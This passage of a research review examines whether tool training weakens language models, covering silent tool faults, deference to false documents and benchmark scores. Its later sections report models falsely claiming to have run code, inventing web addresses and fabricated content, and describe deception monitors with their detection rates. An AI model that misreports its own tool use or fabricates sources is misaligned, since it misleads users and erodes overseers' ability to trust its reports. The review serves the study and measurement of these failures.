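Kraishan also asked two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly whether each result was what they expected. Detection of wrong values stayed about the same, at 60.6% without the instruction and 59.6% with it. Kraishan suggests that Sun and colleagues' warning may have worked better because their models had only one result to examine. The wording may also matter, since Sun and colleagues told their models that the tool could be wrong, while Kraishan only asked for a check.

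### Does reasoning help?

From each family, Kraishan tested a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, and an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Across all four faults, the reasoning models treated fewer results as problems than the ordinary models did, at 82.0% against 88.2% for Claude, 78.6% against 82.5% for DeepSeek and 67.5% against 84.0% for Qwen. On average, the reasoning models were 9.3 percentage points less likely to flag a problem but 10.4 points more likely to change their next action. Recovery was about the same for both types.

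Kraishan suggests that longer reasoning helps a model find another course of action more than it helps it check a value. But the judge could count a problem only if the agent mentioned it, so a reasoning model that found the error while thinking and tried something else without mentioning it would also score low on detection and high on changing course.

Reasoning helped in other tests. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from reasoning before each action, fabrication after partial data rose from 38% to 52%. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that the reasoning version of one Qwen model completed 41.9% of tasks with unreliable tools, compared with 37.2% for the ordinary version. Both results measure whether the final answer was right, which matters more to a user than whether agents detect faults, though neither result isolates detection. Three pairs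 of models are too few to conclude that reasoning makes agents less careful.

### From detection to recovery

Tasks with several routes make it easier to see whether an agent can work around a bad result. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built ToolMaze, which has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. They ran each task with working tools and again with four kinds of fault, each either open or silent and either temporary or permanent. A silent fault might return a negative number of items in stock. If the fault was temporary, repeating the call returned the right value.

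The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed, for five of the nine models. The last column shows results when the prompt included a warning about tool failures and ways to recover from them.

| Model | Working tools | Temporary open fault | Temporary silent fault | Temporary silent fault, with warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 5.8 | 27.8 |
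| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 6.8 | 43.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8 | 60.0 | 8.0 | 14.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 42.3 | 3.3 | 9.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate fell from 75% to about 6% with the temporary silent fault, even though calling the tool once more would have fixed it. The warning helped Gemini most and did not help MiniMax.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how often agents recovered from a fault they had encountered, whether or not they finished the task. With the warning, the average recovery rate was 81.4% for temporary open faults and 27.7% for temporary silent ones. For permanent faults, it was 38.1% when the fault was open and 17.6% when it was silent. Averaged across temporary and permanent faults, recovery was about 37 percentage points lower for silent faults than for open ones.

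Recovery from tool faults seems to improve slowly with model size. Among six open-weight models, each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in tasks completed with working tools, but only 4.9 points in recovery. The trend is rough because the models come from several developers and differ in more than size. The recovery score also includes open faults, so it doesn't show how detection of silent faults changes with size.

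ToolBench-X, a benchmark by Tian and colleagues, has 1,106 tasks, and every fault leaves at least one way to reach the right answer. The best of 12 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, completed 51.3% of the tasks, compared with 45.3% for GPT-5.4 and 41.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These scores are less informative about silent faults than ToolMaze's, because many of the faults produce an error or only change the format of the output. Conflicts between sources are the closest to silent faults. The 12 models averaged 32% on those and 33% on failed executions, so visible faults aren't always easier to overcome.

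On a sample of 200 tasks, five models scored 35 to 50 points lower with faulty tools than with working ones. Tian and colleagues then let the models retry the tasks they had failed. A short description of what was wrong with the tools raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 points, while ten extra rounds without a description raised it by only 3.5 to 11.5. They conclude that the main difficulty is diagnosing the fault.

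*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It describes a program that learns rules from fault-free runs, such as that a price is always positive. If a result breaks a rule, the program leaves the result unchanged but adds a note naming the problem and listing other tools the agent could use. On 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, these notes raised average completion for four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. In separate controls, a warning without the list of tools brought no gain, and more detail about the fault made no detectable difference.

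The two results may both be right. Many of the ToolBench-X faults can be fixed by repeating a call or converting a value, so a good description of the fault nearly contains the fix. In the harder ToolMaze tasks, an agent that knows a value is wrong still has to find another way to complete the task. The ToolBench-X agents also received the descriptions only after the benchmark had established that they had failed, and a deployed agent would have no such signal.

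Panthi and Abdelfattah's program flagged 79.6% of the silent faults in an audit of difficult ToolMaze tasks and only 1.39% of correct results. The program does no arithmetic and has no information about the world beyond its rules, so a system's good fault detection isn't evidence that its model has retained ability. On a set of faults based on real incidents, detection fell to 46% for those its learned rules didn't cover, and the notes didn't improve task completion.

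Kaynar and colleagues found a similar limit when they had a second model supervise the agent and a program check its final answer against the tool outputs. Across all faults, this cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%, but when the tool returned only partial data, it fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The program can miss these errors because a total calculated correctly from half the rows agrees with everything the tool returned. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the supervisor never intervened, because it waited for an error message.

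A silent fault can also start outside the tool. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse collection of scientific tools, traces such failures through the agent, connecting software, online service and tool. A correct tool can still deliver a wrong result if the software between it and the agent alters the request or omits a known limitation.

### A false document against a correct memory

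A search engine gives no warning when it returns a false page. Researchers can test this fault more cleanly than most, because they can first check whether the model knows the right answer. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions from PopQA, many of them about films and books, then asked again with one false sentence before the question, such as one naming the wrong director.

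| Model | Right alone | Adopts the false answer | Drops a correct answer | Adopts it after answering first | Adopts it when told to use own knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 93.2% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 56.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
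| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 77.5% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

The second column of scores includes questions that the model couldn't answer anyway, where it had no correct answer to abandon. The third column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly, and the prompt in that test included its earlier answer. GPT-5.5 still abandoned 98.2% of its correct answers.

The models resisted the false answer more when their own answer appeared as an earlier turn in the conversation. They also held on to well-known facts more firmly than obscure ones. In this set-up, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer for 94.6% of the most obscure third of subjects and 71.0% of the best-known third. DeepSeek was less firm than its 53.4% suggests, because about a quarter of its answers matched neither the sentence nor its original answer.

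The last column shows that the knowledge was still in the weights. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The three commercial models rarely adopted the false answer under these instructions. When he told them to use only the document, all five models adopted the false answer every time. These percentages leave out answers that matched neither source. The breakdown by fame implies that such answers were common in the own-knowledge test and made up about half of Gemini's, so a model that avoided the false answer didn't always give the remembered one.

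A model may repeat the false sentence without believing it. If someone states who directed a film and immediately asks who directed it, it is reasonable to interpret the question as a request to repeat the name. The near-total deference in the second column is therefore better evidence of how models interpret prompts than of how easily a search result would mislead them.

The quality of the document matters too. Jeripity Venkata compares two earlier experiments. In one, researchers only swapped names in existing passages, and models kept their own answers about 47% of the time. In the other, the false passages were fluent and consistent, and models changed their answers about 96% of the time. Larger models don't seem to be better protected. *MillStone* (2025) reports that in ConflictBank, a 2024 collection of conflicting claims and evidence, larger models were more susceptible than smaller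 ones from the same family.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, used longer passages. They altered the documents for 2,250 questions and measured how often Gemini 2.5 Flash still answered correctly.

| What the model received | Name swapped | Contradiction added | Date shifted | Distracting evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No document | 43.7% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 44.4% |
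| Altered document | 58.4% | 56.0% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| Altered document, told to check for conflict | 79.3% | 75.4% | 70.0% | 69.2% |
| Altered document, guided comparison | 88.0% | 83.2% | 71.3% | 69.9% |

In the guided comparison, the model writes down the document's answer and its own, finds the statement where they disagree, and then chooses between them. This helped most with swapped names and contradictions. Simply telling the model to override the document when it conflicted with established facts achieved much of the same gain.

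The model did better with an altered document than with none, so the altered documents must still have contained useful evidence, and these scores don't measure how often the model rejected false documents. When names were swapped, the model gave twice as many right answers with the guided comparison as it did alone, so these answers can't all have come from memory.

With ordinary retrieval, Gemini scored 63.0% on average across the four kinds of alteration, and three Claude models scored between 76.0% and 79.4%. Gemini had also written the alterations, so it may have been unusually prone to accept them. When Chen, Qian and colleagues supplied documents that asserted common misconceptions, accuracy with ordinary retrieval fell to 15.0%. They describe this as a worst case, and the test did not measure how often a real search returns such a document.

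### When the model should give way

Deferring to a tool is often the right choice. Suppose that a calculator is right with probability t and the model with probability m, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the calculator is the one that's right are

t(1 − m) : m(1 − t)

Suppose a calculator is right with probability t = 0.999, a model's own answer is right with probability m = 0.90, and their errors are independent. When only one of them is right, the odds are 111 to 1 that it is the calculator. A model that always overruled this calculator would be wrong far more often than one that always copied it. Fault tests reverse these odds by making the tool wrong much more often than usual. Even with a normally reliable calculator, a model should still reject a negative product of two positive numbers, because it can be surer of the sign than of the digits.

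Models sometimes trust their own reasoning too much. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined more than 32,000 cases of models solving mathematics problems with tools. In 40–60% of the wrong answers, the model's reasoning contradicted the tool's output, and in more than half of these conflicts the model sided with its own reasoning. In the broken-calculator test, by contrast, models deferred to the tool. The tool was not necessarily right in every conflict, since the model may have given it the wrong program.

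Resistance to new information does the most harm when facts change. A model trained before an election needs to accept a correct report of who won, however often its training text named the previous office-holder. Yet *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were hardest to persuade on changeable and disputed facts. A fact's changeability predicted resistance better than its subject's fame did. Jeripity Venkata found that only fame mattered in his own questions, but most of them were about stable facts, such as who directed a film.

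An instruction to rely on stored knowledge could make this problem worse. It protected the commercial models from nearly all of Jeripity Venkata's false sentences, but he didn't test it on true sentences that corrected an outdated or mistaken answer. A model that ignored every document would get a perfect score on his test. To distinguish good judgement from ignoring everything, a test needs both true and false documents, just as Sun and colleagues mixed correct calculator results with wrong ones. The useful score is the share of true corrections that a model accepts minus the share of false ones it accepts, which is zero for a model that accepts all of them or none.

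## Released models: scores without tools and failures in use

In the fault tests, researchers broke the tools on purpose. The scores that developers publish for released models and the failures that users notice are also evidence about whether tool training weakens models. If it did, scores without tools should have stalled or fallen since developers began teaching nearly all models to search and run code.

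Large models show no such fall. Small models recall far fewer facts than large ones, but the only drop from one small model to the next has a simpler explanation than lost knowledge. None of these scores has a matched control, though. OpenAI has never released a version of GPT-5 trained the same way but without tools, and developers disclose little about their training. A score that rises from one generation to the next could still be lower than it would have been if the model had trained without tools.

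### Recall without a search engine

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, is the most widely used test of recall. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), it has 4,326 short factual questions, and GPT-4o and Claude each answered fewer than half correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores for seven models without web access. The last column below is the remainder, presumably questions the model declined to answer.

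| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| GPT-5 main (its successor) | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5 thinking (its successor) | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking-mini (its successor) | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-5 thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% |

The large models barely changed. They gained 1 and 2 points, and chance alone can shift the difference between two models by that much on a test of this length.

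The small thinking-mini model scored 2 points below o4-mini, but it declined to answer half of the questions, while o4-mini answered nearly all of them. If thinking-mini had guessed on the questions it declined and got one in 25 right, it would have matched o4-mini, so the gap is poor evidence that it had less stored knowledge.

The gap between large and small models of the same generation is much wider, at 33 points between GPT-5 thinking and thinking-mini. OpenAI doesn't publish the models' sizes, but Li's results on open-weight models would predict a gap in this direction whether or not the models had learned to use tools.

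According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI trained the models both to browse well and to make fewer errors when relying on their own knowledge, because ChatGPT browses by default but many developers use the models without browsing. In tests of long factual answers, GPT-5 thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, with browsing on or off. However, a model can also do well on one of those tests, FactScore, by writing vaguely.

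### How declining to answer distorts the scores

Google later produced a cleaner, 1,000-question version of the test. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) describes it as a measure of what a model has stored, to be run without tools. The research group Epoch AI runs this version itself, and its *SimpleQA Verified* page shows how misleading such scores can be. When Epoch gave the models only the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. Because of its refusals, Haiku could not have scored above 18%, however many of the answers it had stored.

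In August 2026, Epoch began adding a note to each question that described the test as a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch withdrew the older scores, in which a new model that declined many questions could easily have appeared to know less than an old one that guessed.

Google's own scoring method takes refusals into account differently. It combines *c*, the share of all questions that the model gets right, with *a*, the share it gets right among those it attempts:

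score = 2ca / (c + a)

A model that attempts 250 of the 1,000 questions and gets 200 right has c = 0.20 and a = 0.80, for a score of 0.32. A model that attempts every question and gets 320 right also scores 0.32. The formula rewards caution, which helps in choosing a chatbot but not in measuring how much a model has forgotten.

The choice of questions could also hide a real decline in recall. OpenAI selected SimpleQA questions that were difficult for GPT-4, and later filtering favoured questions that were difficult for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This lowers those models' scores, so their successors look better by comparison. The recall test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has the same weakness, because it includes only questions that were difficult for models. Its questions are still a fairer sample of useful knowledge, since they reflect what users ask about and have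 answers in Wikipedia.

Some increases are too large for these problems to explain easily. Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA*, a collection of published results, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 54.0% and Gemini 3 Pro at 69.3%, apparently without search. Scores in the list range from 28.0% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 74.0% for Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. GPT-5 is listed at 51.3%, nearly 4 points below the score OpenAI reported, so differences between test set-ups can exceed the changes between OpenAI's generations. Those differences are unlikely to explain Gemini's 15-point gain, but leaked questions could explain part of it. Epoch suspects that another model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, had seen the test questions in training.

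### Mathematics and expert questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions written by experts in many subjects. Most of the scores developers advertise for it come from tests that allow the model to use tools. In AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* listing, the best score rises from 53.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview in April, and two more Claude models reach 64.5% in June. Nearly every entry is labeled "with tools", so the list can't show whether the models also improved without them.

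Anthropic published scores without tools for two of these models, 40.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.8% for Mythos Preview. Accuracy without tools rose by nearly 17 points, while accuracy with tools rose by less than 12. The gap shrank from 13.1 points to 7.9, much as it did in one of Ma and colleagues' crop-and-zoom models.

The gap shrank mainly because Mythos Preview failed fewer questions without tools. It failed 43%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6, and for both models tools brought a net gain equal to about a fifth of the failed questions. The two models may differ in size, and Anthropic cautioned that Mythos Preview might have memorised some of the answers. Still, a model that had come to depend on its tools would be unlikely to produce these figures.

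Scores on school mathematics competitions have also risen. OpenAI reported 94.6% for GPT-5 on the 2025 AIME without tools, and 100% for GPT-5.2 four months later. The test can't measure gains beyond a perfect score, and OpenAI has since moved to harder ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, but evaluators normally let models run Python on that benchmark, so the score isn't reliable evidence of unaided skill.

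Competition problems are also a poor test of long calculations. Without code, even Sol 5.6 failed nearly all the deep problems in Koplow and colleagues' logic task. No published series tracks results on that kind of task across model generations, so a decline in models' ability to do long calculations without tools could have gone unnoticed.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found one sign that recent training has helped models less when they work without tools. Three of its four measures of progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, but the fourth, based on machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, kept rising at a steady pace. Models in that test have five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. The limit of five attempts could matter as much as the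 missing tools, and the steady rise doesn't show that models lost any ability.

### What the pretraining record measures

A longer record, published by OpenAI in November 2026, gives the pretraining loss of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5. Base models have finished pretraining but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so the record covers what models learn before most of their tool training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most progress in AI comes from training better predictors of text, and he proposes this loss as a common measure for safety standards.

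Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. Averaging over all T tokens in the test text gives

loss = −(1/T) · Σ_t ln p(x_t | x_<t)

where, as before, x_<t is the text before token x_t. The result is also called log-perplexity, since perplexity is e raised to this number.

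overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Converting these back into probabilities, the models gave the true next token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss record for the evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Most of the early improvement came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, which came almost three years earlier. OpenAI's models gained search, code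 execution and reasoning during those years, while the loss of their base models hardly changed.

Observers disagree about the sudden improvement in 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the improvement may be a measurement artefact, and thezvi notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer during the period and had little held-out text to test on. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve in December. It also falls, so at least the general direction isn't limited to OpenAI.

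The contents of the test matter more to the question of lost capacities than the cause of the acceleration does. OpenAI measures the loss on code from its own repositories. Recalling facts about the world contributes little to predicting code, because much of a program follows from the rules of the programming language or repeats names from a few lines earlier. The loss is also an average, like RETRO's score, so it can hide forgotten facts.

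Code may be a better proxy for other text than this suggests. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models and got similar results whether he calculated the loss on code, web text or mixed pretraining data. But the average loss over web text can also hide forgotten facts.

The timing of the measurement is a bigger limitation. Kaplan stresses that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. This record therefore can't show how reinforcement learning with a search engine affects a model's memory. It could reveal abilities that a model never acquired in pretraining, but not those that later training overwrote.

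Ivanov's main result is that among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). If training after the loss is measured can add that much capability, it could also remove some without changing the loss.

Predicting one token at a time also differs from solving a problem by writing out the steps. OpenAI notes that written reasoning doesn't lower the loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use several output tokens, which might explain why the loss broke its trend but broader capability indexes didn't. A model that multiplies by writing out each partial product could become better or worse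 at multiplication with little change in its loss on code.

### Developers who want less knowledge in the weights

Some prominent developers would welcome a loss of stored facts. In June 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that would run on a personal computer and sacrifice encyclopedic knowledge for general ability. In his example, the model wouldn't store the date William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it would vaguely recognise the name and could look the date up.

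Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made similar remarks at a conference that month. His ideal was a very small model with superhuman reasoning, an enormous context and access to every tool imaginable. He thought it wouldn't matter much whether the model itself contained the relevant knowledge.

*Jan-nano Technical Report* (2025), by Alan Dao and Dinh Bach Vu, describes a working model built on this principle. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to find information instead of remembering it. With search tools, the resulting model scored 83.2% on SimpleQA. GPT-5 thinking, presumably a far larger model, scored 55% without search. As with the small models pretrained to look facts up, this compares searching with remembering, so it doesn't show whether the training erased any of Qwen3-4B's knowledge.

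These aims make low recall in a small model hard to interpret, because a SimpleQA score can't show whether the cause is the model's size, tool training or a deliberate choice of training text. The published scores for the largest models give no sign that developers have put the idea into practice, since Gemini's recall rose sharply and OpenAI's stayed level. Raschka also describes current practice as storing knowledge in the model during pretraining, then teaching the model to draw on it in later training.

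Karpathy's example also implies a limit on how much a model can safely forget. To look up William the Conqueror, the model must recognise that he was a king and that a reign has an end date. To reject a page that gives his year of death as 1807, it needs at least a rough idea of when he lived.

### Tool use that never happened

In April 2025, the research group Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The version it tested couldn't run code but repeatedly claimed that it had. When a user asked for a large random prime number, the model gave one and claimed to have checked it with a program, then made excuses when the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code on its own laptop.

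Testing a number that large for primality is far beyond what a model can reliably do without tools, so o3 hadn't lost an ability here but had failed to say that it lacked one. A plausible cause is that o3 could usually run code during training, which would have made "I ran this in Python" a common step toward a correct answer. Transluce couldn't check this because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trained the model.

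Earlier models without tools did similar things. Futurism's *Scheming AI* describes how OpenAI's o1-preview, when it had to supply references, wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't retrieve real web addresses and so should format plausible ones. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini for the result of a piece of code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They report that when a request exceeds a reasoning model's abilities, its reasoning often shows that it knows its claim of success is false. Neither case requires a model to have grown used to a tool, so tool training can't be the only cause of such claims.

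Users of the released o3 complained of the same habit. *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, by thezvi, collects reports, including one from the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who found that the model tried to slip fabricated information into his email drafts. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* covers a longer trial, in which 16 models worked as agents on their own computers for dozens to hundreds of hours each. The organisers saw many self-serving falsehoods, but no case in which an agent wrote down an intention to lie and then lied.

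Such cases establish that the failure occurs, but not how often. They could overstate the rate, because people share conversations in which something odd happened and rarely post those in which the model correctly reported that it couldn't run code. They could also understate it, because a convincing fabrication is less likely to be noticed than a clumsy one.

### Broken browsing in OpenAI's system cards

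OpenAI has measured fabrication more systematically. In its broken-browsing test, the model must answer questions that require the web, but every call to the browsing tool returns an error. In a related test, the model gets a question about an image without the image. The GPT-5 card and OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, give the share of responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive. The two cards may have used different versions of each test.

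| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browsing tool broken | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Image missing, flexible answer format | – | – | 34.1% | 54% |
| Image missing, strict answer format | – | – | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Image missing, format not specified | 87% | 9% | – | – |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |

The fall from 61% to 11% followed a change in training. OpenAI had seen earlier models invent information when a tool was unreliable. While training GPT-5, it disabled tools or made them return error codes, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't finish the task. The test closely resembles this training, so the low rates since then are good evidence that training can reduce fabrication after open faults. They are weaker evidence about kinds of failure that the training didn't include, and they don't cover silent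 faults.

GPT-5.2 answered questions about absent images far more often than GPT-5.1 did, though its broken-browsing rate stayed level. OpenAI attributes part of the rise to prompts that require a strict format, such as a single integer, which leaves no room to explain that the image is missing. But the rate also rose by 20 points when the format was flexible.

These tests don't measure whether the model could have answered from its weights. Some questions that seem to require a search have well-known answers, and a useful model would give the answer and say that it couldn't check it. Rewarding only an admission of failure could teach a model to withhold what it knows, and OpenAI's published deception rates would still improve.

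OpenAI also looks for deception in ordinary use by having another model read the reasoning behind a sample of responses. This monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a near-final GPT-5. OpenAI later reported 7.7% for GPT-5.1 and 1.6% for GPT-5.2. The categories include lying about what a tool returned or which tools ran, invented citations, and overconfidence, and OpenAI does not report the tool-related share of these totals. On an internal test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. If deception is rarer in ordinary use than in that test set, a larger share of the flags in ordinary use will be false alarms.

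OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) adds a category for using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations, a behaviour OpenAI had found in GPT-5.1. To estimate how often GPT-5.4 would deceive users, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.2 and had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply. OpenAI acknowledges that the original circumstances of a conversation are hard to reconstruct. This is especially difficult when tools are involved, since a search repeated weeks later may return different pages.

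### False pages in real search results

Chatbots with working search tools can repeat what unreliable sites publish. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests ten leading chatbots with false claims circulating online. It presents each claim as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it. In August 2025, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 35% of their responses, up from 18% a year earlier.

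NewsGuard links the rise in repeated falsehoods to web search, which most of the chatbots had gained over the year. In the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. By subtraction, the share of responses that neither repeated a falsehood nor declined to answer rose from 51% to 65%. The chatbots became more likely both to repeat a falsehood and to correct one because they had stopped declining to answer.

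Some of the false pages were put online deliberately. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested the same number of chatbots on claims from the Pravda network, a group of sites that republishes Russian propaganda in many languages and has few human readers. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time, and some cited the network's articles as sources. A citation shows that search supplied the page, but an uncited claim could equally have come from the weights, since the training text may also have included the network's articles.

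NewsGuard chose these claims because they were false and spreading, and many of its prompts assumed they were true, so these rates are probably much higher than the error rate for everyday searches. The audits also can't connect the errors to lost abilities, because they didn't test the same claims on each chatbot with search switched off. If a model rejected a claim from memory but repeated it after a search, its knowledge would be intact and the search result would have overridden it, as the false sentences did in Jeripity Venkata's experiment. If it repeated the claim both times, switching off search would not have helped.
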